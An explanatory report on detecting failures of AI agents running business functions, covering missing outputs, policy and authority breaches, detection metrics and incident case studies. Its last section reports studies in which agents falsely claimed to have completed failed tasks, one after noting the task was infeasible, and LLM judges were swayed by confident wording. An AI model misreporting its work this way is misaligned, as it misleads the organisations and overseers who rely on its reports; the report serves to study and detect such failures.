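# Detecting when an AI-run function fails: missing outputs, policy violations and authority breaches

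## What an AI-run function is and what a monitor compares it with

An AI-run function is ongoing work in an organisation, such as paying invoices or answering customers, that AI agents carry out without a person doing or approving each step. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and takes them through software tools. For example, it may open an email, look up an order in a database and send an instruction to a bank. An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for and gets its authority from. The principal of a company's agent is normally the company, which acts through its managers.

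An AI-run function can stop producing what it should, break a rule, or do something nobody authorised it to do, and organisations do not always have a way of finding out. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes the legal department of a major aerospace company, where staff without engineering training had built an agent that had begun to handle sensitive work. Someone asked how the department would learn that the agent had stopped working correctly and who would receive the alert, and nobody could answer. Levy and Berger believe the same pattern is repeating in procurement, finance and other departments worldwide, though they offer only this case as evidence.

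### Agents and conventional automation

Offices automated routine work long before language models could do any of it. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, give the example of a bot that takes an incoming invoice from an email, extracts the data and enters them into another system. Its programmers have fixed every step. When a case turns up for which they wrote no procedure, such a system may halt or wait for a person. Larger processes run on workflow engines, programs that execute a diagram of the process, and there too, in the words of *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026), "what is not encoded cannot happen". This makes some failures easy to define. The diagram lists everything the system may do, so a case that has stopped halfway through it is a fault on its face. (Wrong rules or wrong data can still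 lead such a system to pay the wrong people, and it will do so with perfect regularity.)

*Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which language models and tools follow code paths set by programmers, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. In practice, an agent is a loop in which the model picks a tool, reads the result and uses it to pick the next tool, until it finishes the task or reaches a stopping condition such as a maximum number of rounds. The model chooses the steps, their order and their number as it works, so no diagram can lay them out in advance. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, and warns that their errors can compound. A system in which a model reads the amount off a scanned invoice and ordinary code does everything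 else is a workflow by this definition, even though it uses a language model.

Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, describe agents as free to choose how to act only within a "frame" of constraints and goals that the organisation imposes. Dumas and colleagues also distinguish carrying out a task from orchestrating a process, which means deciding what happens next. Arrangements range from a person orchestrating and handing single tasks to agents, to agents doing both. AI-run functions are near the second end of that range.

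An agent may take different steps to process two nearly identical invoices, and both routes may be acceptable, so a departure from the usual sequence is weak evidence of failure. A monitor instead has to compare the agent's behaviour with what the organisation wanted from the work and what it ruled out.

### An invented example: paying invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent pays about 480 invoices in an eight-hour day, or one a minute. Every payment needs a matching purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered) and a matching delivery receipt. If a supplier sends new bank details, a phone call to the supplier must confirm them before any money goes out. The agent may make payments of up to $10,000 on its own, but the finance manager must approve anything larger.

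The company needs a monitor, which is a system outside the agent that compares records of the agent's behaviour with a standard and raises alarms. If a clerk checked every invoice instead, at three minutes each, one day's payments would take 24 hours of work, and the company would gain little by using an agent.

### What a monitor needs

Computer scientists have studied monitors for decades under the name of runtime verification. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes a monitor as following an execution step by step and giving a verdict on the information available so far. It needs no model of the system's inner workings, which suits language models well enough. To be useful to an organisation, a monitor needs a record of behaviour, a standard to compare that record with, and someone to receive the alarm.

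The record comes in two main forms. A trace records an agent's steps in order, with their inputs and outputs. In the invented example, it would include the invoice the agent opened, the purchase order it looked up and the payment instruction it sent. A system of record is the database treated as authoritative on what happened, which for payments is the bank ledger. The two can differ. If the bank rejects an instruction, the trace contains a payment instruction but the ledger contains no payment.

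A monitor cannot recover information that the record leaves out. Bollig demonstrates this with a toy system in which an error occurs but every observation before and after it is the same as in an execution without the error, so no observer can know that it happened. In another toy system, the error always becomes detectable eventually, but the delay has no upper bound, so an observer cannot know in advance how long detection will take. The invoice agent's errors could easily be undetectable, as in the first system. If the company keeps no record of its telephone calls, a payment to unconfirmed bank details looks the same to the monitor as a payment to confirmed ones.

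The standard has to be something that the record can settle. Bollig's monitors return one of three verdicts: the behaviour satisfies the standard, the behaviour violates it, or the observations so far leave the matter open. If an invoice is unpaid today, the standard "the agent will pay this invoice" remains open, because the agent may pay tomorrow. Adding a deadline, as in "the agent will pay this invoice by Friday", lets Friday's ledger settle the question. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), which presents a monitor for systems of several language-model agents, avoids this problem by testing only for anomalies that a completed history of operations can decide. With this restriction, the paper proves that the monitor catches every anomaly that meets the formal definition and reports nothing else.

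Most business standards are less exact. Levy and Berger propose a looser standard, the readiness contract, which sets out the minimum observable conditions under which an agent is fit for use. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, the conditions might be that it can reach its sources, that test queries return current material, that its tools return the expected fields, that its output has the required structure, and that it has a valid owner. A failed condition is evidence that people should stop relying on the agent until somebody has checked it, even though some of its later answers may be right. Their prototype reports "unknown" when it has no evidence, instead of assuming that nothing is wrong. It gave the expected finding in all six scenarios they wrote to test it, so the idea is workable, but they did not measure how many real failures it would catch.

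The recipient is the easiest of the three to forget. Levy and Berger treat an agent without a valid owner as not ready for operational use, even if everything else works, because no one would receive a warning about it. In the invented example, an alarm about an unapproved payment of $14,000 should reach the finance manager, who can ask the bank to try to recover the money. The alarm would be almost useless if it appeared only on a screen that no one reads until Monday.

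### Detecting a failure and preventing it

Prevention stops a failure before it happens, as when a payment system refuses any instruction above $10,000 without the finance manager's approval, while detection finds it afterwards, as when a monitor reads the ledger every hour and reports such payments. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) gives detection monitors a separate model, in which a monitor analyses a trace and issues a verdict on it. Auditors also distinguish preventive controls from detective ones. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that the US Government Accountability Office writes for federal managers, stresses preventive controls but gives examples of both in an appendix.

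Preferring prevention makes sense for payments, since they may be hard to reverse. But prevention has two weaknesses. Someone must foresee the unwanted act and place a control at a point it will pass through, which is harder when a model chooses the steps. Prevention also doesn't help when the agent fails to act, so an organisation that blocks every bad payment it can think of still needs a way to notice when legitimate payments stop.

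### Three failures and their standards

Each of the three failures has its own standard. For a missing output, the standard is an expectation of output, and the failure is a result that was due by a stated time but is absent from the system of record. In the invented example, an invoice with a matching order and receipt is due on Friday, and the ledger shows no payment that evening.

A policy violation is an act, omission or sequence of acts that breaks a rule the organisation has adopted or is bound by. The monitor compares what the agent did with that rule. For example, the agent violates policy if it pays an invoice that has no delivery receipt. It also violates policy if it pays to new bank details before the required telephone call, which a monitor can judge only from the order of the steps.

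For an authority breach, the monitor compares the agent's act with its grant of authority, which is the power that an entitled principal has given it to act for a given purpose and within given limits. An act outside that grant is a breach. If the invented agent pays $14,000 without approval, it has exceeded its grant even if the bank's software accepted the instruction, because an agent's credentials may permit acts that its principal has not authorised.

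### Four measures of detection

Monitors both miss failures and raise false alarms, and researchers describe these errors with four measures. Suppose 480 invoices come up for payment in one day, and a careful review later finds that the agent mishandled 20 and handled the other 460 properly. The example counts invoices rather than payments because payments the agent never made would otherwise be left out. The monitor's alarms were distributed as follows.

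| | Monitor raised an alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent mishandled the invoice | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Agent handled it properly | 23 | 437 | 460 |
| Total | 38 | 442 | 480 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags, here 23 of 460, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, here 15 of 38, or about 39%. Because the false-alarm rate and precision can give very different impressions of the same day's work, a reader needs both.

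Many monitors give each case a risk score and leave people to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Researchers often evaluate these monitors by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In an invented example, an agent mishandles two invoices, which score 0.9 and 0.4, and handles three properly, which score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one failure and one success (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks cases, but not how many alarms people will have to handle each day.

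### Where the failures fall in NIST's categories

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The team began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly with the help of three language models. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although the document also gives a total of over 250.) The literature review grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The survey is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure how well any monitoring works.

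Several of the worries concern the three things that a monitor needs: records, standards and recipients for its findings. Participants complained that logs were scattered across distributed infrastructure. They asked how to set a baseline and how large a deviation should prompt a review, and some pointed to the lack of reliable data on which outputs are correct, which is needed to fill in a table like the one above. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

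Rao and colleagues divided monitoring into six categories. The table below lists them, with a right-hand column added here to show where the three failures fit.

| Category | What it measures | Failures that fall there |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Missing outputs, where the agent itself stops doing the work |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure maintains consistent service | Missing outputs, where a server or connection is down |
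| Human factors | Interactions between people and the system, including quality and transparency | None directly |
| Security | Where the system is vulnerable to attack and misuse | Policy violations and authority breaches that an attacker brings about |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, regulations, standards, controls and guidelines | Policy violations; authority breaches where a written control sets the limit |
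| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, such as those on human flourishing | None directly |

Missing outputs and policy violations fit easily into the monitoring categories. Many of them belong under operational and compliance monitoring, which made up a smaller share of the material than the other categories. For functionality, people mostly wanted to know how to monitor, whereas for compliance they were less sure what to monitor for, so the problem there is with the standard rather than the monitoring tool.

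Delegated authority has no category of its own among the six. If the invented company has written its $10,000 limit into a list of controls, a compliance monitor can catch the unapproved payment of $14,000. But an approval might be on file from an employee who had no power to give it. The paperwork would then be complete, with no attacker involved and the software working as designed. Whether the payment was in order would depend on who may give authority to whom, and none of the six definitions depends on that. The field has not overlooked the subject. Rao and colleagues note that their categories overlap, and they cite a proposal to extend OAuth 2.0, the standard protocol for authorisation on the web, with credentials made for agents, but they cite it as an example under the general lack of standards. An organisation that based its monitoring on the six categories alone could cover them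 all without anyone checking whether its agents had the authority to do what they did.

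## Missing outputs and lost visibility

An output counts as missing only once its deadline has passed. If the invented company has to pay an invoice by Friday, the payment is not missing on Wednesday, even if the agent has already lost the invoice. Missing outputs are easy to overlook because they leave no record to check. A payment to the wrong account creates a ledger entry that somebody can question, but the first sign of an unpaid invoice may be a call from the supplier.

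### Four causes of silence

Suppose the finance manager checks the monitor at 11:00 and sees no payments since 10:30. The agent normally pays one invoice a minute, so something seems wrong, but there are at least four possible explanations. Perhaps no invoices were due. The agent may have stopped working, for instance because its bank login expired. It may have sent payment instructions that never reached the bank. Or it may be paying invoices as usual while the monitor has lost its connection to the ledger.

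Only the lost connection is an observability gap, a period or area in which the monitor's data cannot show whether the function is working. Suppliers may or may not be receiving payments during the gap, so the screen should read "unknown" rather than "0 payments". The table shows how to distinguish the four causes.

| Cause of the silence | Check | What the check finds | Is an output missing once the deadline passes? |
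|---|---|---|---|
| No work was due | Count the invoices due, using a source other than the agent | None | No |
| The function stopped | Look for recent steps in the trace | Invoices are due, but the agent has sent no payment instructions | Yes |
| The output went astray | Compare the instructions in the trace with the entries in the ledger | The agent sent instructions, but the ledger has no matching entries | Yes |
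| The monitor went blind | Read the ledger directly, or put a known test entry through the monitor | The ledger contains payments that the monitor does not show, or the test entry never appears | Unknown until someone reads the ledger |

It makes sense to test the monitor first, because the other checks may rely on its data. The causes can occur together, for example when one network fault stops the agent and cuts off the monitor.

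An agent's reply can be lost before it reaches the user. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac and sent the results to its owner through messaging apps. After finishing a task, the agent wrote notes to HEARTBEAT.md, a filename the system reserved for another purpose. If that file contained any text, the system instructed the model to reply with a bare acknowledgement whenever nothing needed attention. The messaging gateway stripped out these acknowledgements. For 13 hours, the owner got no answer to any message, although the agent replied each time and every component worked as designed. Comparing the replies sent with the replies delivered would have exposed the problem. Wu's system now blocks the agent's ordinary file tools from writing to reserved files.

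### Why an absence needs a deadline

At any point, a monitor has seen only a finite part of an agent's history. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives formal definitions that show what can be determined from such a record. It models a program's execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of executions that meet some requirement.

A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning such that any execution with the same beginning also violates P. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and a finite record can prove it. For example, "The agent never pays more than $10,000 without approval" is a safety property. A single unapproved payment of $14,000 violates it, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

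A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of an execution can be continued so that the whole execution satisfies P. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is guaranteed service, where every request is eventually satisfied. "Every invoice is eventually paid" has the same form. No finite record can refute it, so a monitor like Bollig's would remain inconclusive and never raise an alarm.

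"Every invoice is paid within five days" is a safety property because once the fifth day ends without a payment, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. The deadline lets a monitor detect the failure by checking whether the invoice is still unpaid at the end of day five.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, an agent may be required never to pay an invoice twice (safety) and to pay each invoice eventually (liveness). A finite record can prove that the agent violated the first requirement but not the second, because it could still pay later. If a company's standards don't set due times, its monitors can detect wrong actions but not a failure to act.

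The deadline also needs a clock that runs independently of the agent. Some monitors run checks only when a new event arrives. If the agent stops, no events arrive, so these monitors never check the deadline.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

If a five-day deadline is the only check, an agent that stops on Monday morning might go unnoticed until the end of the week. This delay is the detection lag, the time from the start of a failure until someone who can act on it finds out. To shorten it, organisations also watch for earlier, less direct signs of trouble.

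A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals, say every minute, to show that it is running. A watchdog timer is a clock in a separate program that counts down from a set interval, say three minutes, and restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. If none arrives for three minutes, the clock reaches zero and the watchdog raises an alarm.

A heartbeat proves only that a process is running. Suppose the bank locks the example agent's account and the agent spends the morning retrying its login. It can still send a heartbeat every minute without paying anyone. The company could instead reset the watchdog only when a new payment appears in the ledger. That would test the output, but the watchdog would also go off on a morning when no invoices were due.

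Watchdogs fail too. One in Wu's system crashed on a piece of malformed text and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. Wu fixed this by giving the watchdog its own heartbeat, a file that it keeps updating and whose age an independent job can check.

The alarm must also reach somebody. When the message gateway in Wu's system went down for nine hours, three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours suppressed alerts on both channels, including the one meant for emergencies. Another program wrote a warning to a log but alerted no one, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu concluded that an alert should never depend on the component whose failure it reports. Levy and Berger's readiness checks for scheduled agents include the notification path and the date of the last successful run.

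### Counting against expected volume

A monitor can also compare the number of outputs in a period with the number expected. The simplest version raises an alarm whenever a set period passes with no output. The company has to decide how long that period should be.

This calculation assumes that the invented agent makes 60 payments an hour, arriving independently at a constant average rate. If a period of t hours is divided into n very short slices, the chance of a payment in any one slice is about 60t/n, so the chance of no payment in the whole period is about (1 − 60t/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−60t). That is exp(−5), or 0.67%, for five minutes and exp(−10), or 0.0045%, for ten.

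An eight-hour day contains 96 five-minute windows. If every empty window triggers an alarm, a 0.67% chance of a false alarm in each window gives about 0.65 false alarms a day, or roughly three in a working week. With ten-minute windows, there are 48 chances a day at 0.0045% each, which gives one false alarm in about 460 working days.

The longer window delays the alarm. If the agent stops partway through a window in which it has already paid something, the monitor must wait for the next window to finish, so the alarm comes ten to twenty minutes after the stop rather than five to ten. A watchdog timer that resets with each payment would always go off exactly ten minutes after the last payment. However, it would react to any ten-minute gap, including one that straddles two fixed windows, so it would raise a false alarm about once in 47 working days.

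Checking for empty windows is a poor way to detect partial failures. If the agent silently skips half its invoices, it still makes 30 payments an hour, and the ten-minute alarm would take about three days on average to go off. Counting all the payments made each hour works much better. Under the same assumptions, the hourly total has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7, so a total of 30 is nearly four standard deviations below the mean. But if the agent skips only one invoice in 20, the daily total falls from about 480 to about 456, a drop of roughly one standard deviation, which often happens by chance.

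Batch payments violate the assumption that payments arrive independently. If the company pays its invoices in two batches, at 11:00 and 16:00, then 46 of the day's 48 ten-minute windows are empty, and the monitor raises 46 false alarms. The monitor should instead check that each batch reaches the ledger by a deadline, such as 11:15 for the first, and is about the right size. The payment rate may also vary. If it falls to 20 payments an hour over lunch, the chance of an empty ten-minute window rises to 3.6%, and the lunch hour alone produces about one false alarm a week.

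Counting incoming work as well as outgoing work avoids much of this guesswork. An outage of 911, the US emergency number, shows how useful it is to compare the two counts. *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, describes a call-routing hub in Colorado owned by Intrado. The hub numbered each call bound for call centres on an older type of line, up to a maximum that Intrado had programmed in. Shortly before midnight on 9 April 2014, the counter reached that maximum, and the hub stopped connecting calls to 81 call centres in seven states. Over the next six hours, more than 6,600 emergency calls failed.

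The first alarms came an hour later, and the system labelled them "low level" because of a default setting. It then issued several thousand minor alarms, which did not attract the staff's attention. Intrado had a second hub in Miami that could have taken over at once, but the software did not detect the failure, so it did not switch. Staff also lost time on an unrelated outage in Oregon before they found the fault and made the switch by hand at about 6:00. In the middle of the night, an outage like this can look the same to a call centre as a lack of emergencies. Some call centres in California never noticed it, and their officials learned of it only when the FCC's investigators contacted them.

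TCS, the company that supplied routing instructions for emergency calls from Comcast's telephone customers, had a better signal. When a call got through, the call centre typically sent TCS a query about the caller's location. That night, TCS's system registered far fewer location queries than routing requests and raised an alarm. The routing requests showed that people were calling, so a quiet night could not explain the missing queries. Even so, TCS did not notify Comcast until 2:45, almost three hours after the outage began. Comcast served only a small part of Washington State, so TCS may have had few calls to compare.

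After the outage, Intrado added an alarm based on the percentage of calls that each hub processes successfully in a 15-minute period, which should go off whatever the cause of the failure. During the outage, 792 of 6,410 attempted calls in Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina got through, most likely by way of Miami, so an alarm that went off only when calls stopped entirely across those states would have missed it. The FCC concluded after a further investigation that basic safeguards could have prevented the outage. Intrado agreed to pay a fine of $1.4 million, and CenturyLink, the telephone company that had contracted work to Intrado, agreed to pay $16 million.

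### Comparing lists

Sometimes a job produces nothing because nobody started it. Wu's developers wrote a new daily analysis job, tested it, entered it in the register of jobs and deployed it, but they forgot to add it to the computer's schedule, so it never ran. A checking program missed the omission because it searched for only one of two possible warnings. An installation tool also had a bug that could make it report success when the computer had rejected the new schedule. Because the job never ran, it left no log that could show an error.

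The remedy is a program that compares the register of jobs that should exist with the computer's actual schedule and reports any job that appears in only one of them. Wu's system now does this at every audit. For a time, the program also corrected the differences it found, but a bug caused it to create the same duplicate entry three times. Wu has since limited audits to reporting.

This comparison can't detect a job that is on both lists and runs on time but does nothing useful. It also needs a complete register, which is a lot to expect in organisations like the one Levy and Berger describe, where staff build their own agents.

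Reconciliation applies the same idea to individual pieces of work. In the invented example, a program takes each invoice due by today and looks for a ledger entry with the same supplier, invoice number and amount. An invoice with no matching payment may be a missing output, and a payment with no matching invoice also needs an explanation. Reconciliation can therefore find and identify the one skipped invoice in 20 that a daily count would miss. The payment records must come from the ledger, not from the agent's own reports, because an agent may report work it has not done.

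Reconciliation is slow, however. It can't reveal a missing payment before the due date, and the delay may be longer if the bank updates the ledger only once a day. It also misses anything absent from both lists. If an invoice went into a spam folder and nobody entered it, the ledger and the list of invoices still agree, and the company needs the supplier's statement of account to find the gap. An unmatched invoice also isn't always a failure, since the agent may have been right to hold it back.

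### When the monitor fails

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, found that operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had worked without alarms for much of the afternoon. Their alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid data about the grid, but the operators relied on alarms to alert them to problems. FirstEnergy had no alarm to indicate that the alarm system had failed, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in good condition.

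Several clues could have alerted the operators to the alarm failure. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid readings. At 14:32, a neighbouring utility phoned about a power line that had briefly disconnected, and the operator dismissed the report because it did not match his own information. The computer staff knew two servers had failed but did not tell the operators. When the staff restarted the main server at 15:08, its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, but the alarm software was still frozen. Nobody asked the operators whether their alarms were working again. An operator first told the computer staff about the problem at 15:42, by which time three major lines had failed after touching overgrown trees.

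*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry body responsible for the grid's reliability, faulted the operators for not recognising that their alarm system had failed, even though no new alarms had arrived since 14:14. The criticism is fair, but people are poor at noticing when something stops happening, and a machine can do it for them. If the control room had sent a test alarm through the system every ten minutes, the first missing one would have revealed the fault, even if the grid had given no cause for a real alarm.

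MISO, the regional grid coordinator, also lost visibility that day. It normally ran a computer model of the grid every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic trigger while he fixed a problem, forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but further trouble kept the model from full service until 16:04, two minutes before the lines began to fail in a cascade. Comparing declared jobs with those actually running would have caught the forgotten trigger, because the five-minute run was supposed to be active and was not.

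A monitor can also appear to work while testing nothing. In Wu's system, 67 of the automated checks had their code stored under a field name that the checking program did not read. For months, the program ran an empty instruction for each one and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this through sabotage validation, in which the developers deliberately break the rule that a new check is supposed to enforce and confirm that the check fails. One new check still passed, which led them to the other empty ones.

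The longest silent failure in the study lasted 60 days. Backups to an external drive kept failing with a permission error, and the developers tested and rejected six explanations. The operating system was also denying access to their diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Only the operating system's security log revealed the cause. Wu's tools now report denied access separately from an empty result, so that a gap in observability is no longer mistaken for normal operation.

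End-to-end tests can check the function and the monitor together. Google's engineers, in their O'Reilly book on running large systems, call this black-box monitoring, which means testing a system's behaviour as a user would see it. The invented company could submit a one-dollar invoice from a test supplier each morning, then check that the money arrives and that the monitor shows the payment. But Rabenstein (2016) pointed out in a talk to reliability engineers that such tests may differ from real traffic and that rare failures show up only over a long time. For example, the one-dollar test would not detect an agent that mishandles only invoices in foreign currencies.

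### Who notices

Wu's study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system was failing while every automated indicator stayed green. Wu reports that the failures went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days, although the nine-hour gateway outage falls outside that range. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 further checks on how it was set up and running. Yet a person reading the output noticed about 70% of the silent failures, for example when the previous day's analysis had not arrived. In Wu's experience, detecting a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

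Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. The audit could not have fully prevented any of them, though it might have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, it had no check for that type of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards blocked at least half of the problem from recurring in 13 of the 15 cases.

The study has serious limits. It describes one system with one owner, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Wu and an AI collaborator, Anthropic's Claude, classified the incidents without independent coders. Claude also helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu has published the incident reports and the code, so others can check the counts, but nobody outside the project has confirmed the interpretation.

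The selection of incidents matters even more, because an incident qualified only if the automated indicators had missed it. The study was therefore bound to find that unit tests caught almost none of them. For the same reason, the audit's score of 0 out of 15 is weak evidence of how many failures it would catch in general. The study doesn't count failures that the tests caught early, so it can't measure the whole system's recall. It also leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

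The finding that people noticed about 70% of the failures is more informative, because the way the failures were selected did not guarantee it. But Wu gives it as a rough share and warns that it may reflect an unusually attentive owner, who set aside 30 minutes a week just to look at the output. A company that pays 480 invoices a day can't count on anyone reading its output so closely. Its suppliers are the most likely to notice a missing payment, and they may wait weeks before they call.

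## False reports of completed work

A false success occurs when an agent claims to have completed work but the system of record shows that it has not. Suppose an invoice agent writes "Invoice 2217 paid, $3,200" in its daily summary, but the bank rejected the instruction and the ledger shows no payment.

A false report of success gives the company wrong information, whereas the only sign of a missing output is silence. One invoice can involve both failures. If an agent falsely reports on Wednesday that it has paid an invoice due on Friday, the first failure occurs on Wednesday, and the payment becomes a missing output if it still hasn't been made by Friday evening. By checking the report when it arrives, the company can find the problem two days before the deadline. If the company believes the report, it may be worse off than if it had heard nothing, because a clerk who would have chased the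 invoice now thinks it is settled.

If the agent had instead reported that the bank rejected the payment, the supplier would still be unpaid, but somebody could act. Researchers call this an honest failure.

A false success also need not be a lie. An agent lies when it makes a claim it believes to be false in order to deceive someone, and the studies of false success below don't show that. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, found no evidence of strategic deception in the agent they studied. In one of the runs they quote, the model wrote in its working notes that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. That is hard to call an innocent mistake, but it doesn't establish an intention to deceive. A monitor can check the claim against the ledger without settling this question, since the payment is missing either way.

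### How often it happens

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports the largest count, from an analysis of 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test. In each run, a program plays a customer who wants something like a refund or a changed flight, and the agent handles the request with software tools. Another program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and they failed 1,730 times. Advani classed 616 of those failures (36%) as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous.

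| Type of task | Runs | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures | False successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The telecom tasks were the only ones in which the simulated customer could check the state of the system without relying on the agent. Advani hypothesizes that this check makes agents less likely to claim success falsely. The evidence is limited because only one type of task had such a customer, it produced just 15 false successes, and it may differ from the others in further ways.

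Advani labelled the failures with a program that searched the agent's last message for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an admission of failure. A failed run with only a claim was a false success, one with only an admission was an honest failure, and one with both or neither was ambiguous. Human reviewers then labelled 200 of the unambiguous failures before seeing the program's labels, and they agreed with it in 91.5% of cases. If all 361 ambiguous runs were false successes, the overall share of false successes would rise from 36% to 56%.

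The phrase search also doesn't check the database for the specific action the agent claimed. An agent that cancelled a booking it should have kept, then truthfully reported the cancellation, would fail the task and could be counted as a false success. Some of the 616 cases may be wrong actions truthfully reported, but the study doesn't give a number.

The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani read that reasoning and found that the model tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking the database to see whether it had.

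Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps. The labels don't depend on wording, because the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database field when it finishes and separate tests check what it did. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). This covers only the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure, since the other two recorded "success" every time they finished. By Advani's counts, the two designs covered recorded "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their "success" records were false. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and much weaker at the tasks.

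More capable agents make fewer false claims in total, because they fail less often, but they don't necessarily admit the failures that remain. Kumar and colleagues ran an agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate an ordinary desktop computer through its screen. It completed 290 tasks in full, and its average score of 82.9 was above the human reference of 72.4. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Six more runs ran out of steps and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent had a command for declaring failure and never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. (A separate stage of the same system, which examined each task before work began, did turn down 20 of 27 impossible tasks.)

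The agent claimed success on 331 of the 361 tasks, and 64 of those claims (19.3%) were false. Its failure rate across all 361 tasks was 19.7%. On this rough comparison, someone who read the agent's claim of success would have known almost nothing more about whether the task was done than someone who knew only its average performance. These figures cover one system and one set of tasks. On the same tasks, fewer than half of the success claims made by a weaker model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, were true.

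### Language models as judges

People can't read every run, so many organisations would like to use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives a record of the run and decides whether the agent completed the task.

Advani tested five models as judges on about 300 of the tau2-bench runs, with several versions of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at separating false successes from real ones when Advani removed the agent's closing message, but its AUROC was only 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of guessing. The same model scored 0.58 with the message left in, and 0.63 when given the official task specification, including the list of expected actions. The judges seem to do poorly because they take confident language as evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three judges that Advani examined for this rated runs with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs with admissions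 of failure, regardless of the actual outcome.

Advani got better results with much simpler classifiers, which count the words and word pairs in a run and learn which ones tend to go with false success. On tasks absent from the training data, one version scored 0.83 and an even simpler one 0.85. A version trained on everything except the closing message did nearly as well as one trained on that message alone, so the classifiers were probably not just relearning the closing-message phrases used to assign the labels. The larger weakness is that the words associated with false success vary by type of task. A classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70, although 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area brought the simplest version back to between 0.79 and 0.83.

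Advani also reports that, if each method flags the riskiest 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because its test set contains a much larger share of false successes. That share equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall. With the reported precision of 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, it works out to about 7% of the classifier's runs and 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most about 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the better comparison.

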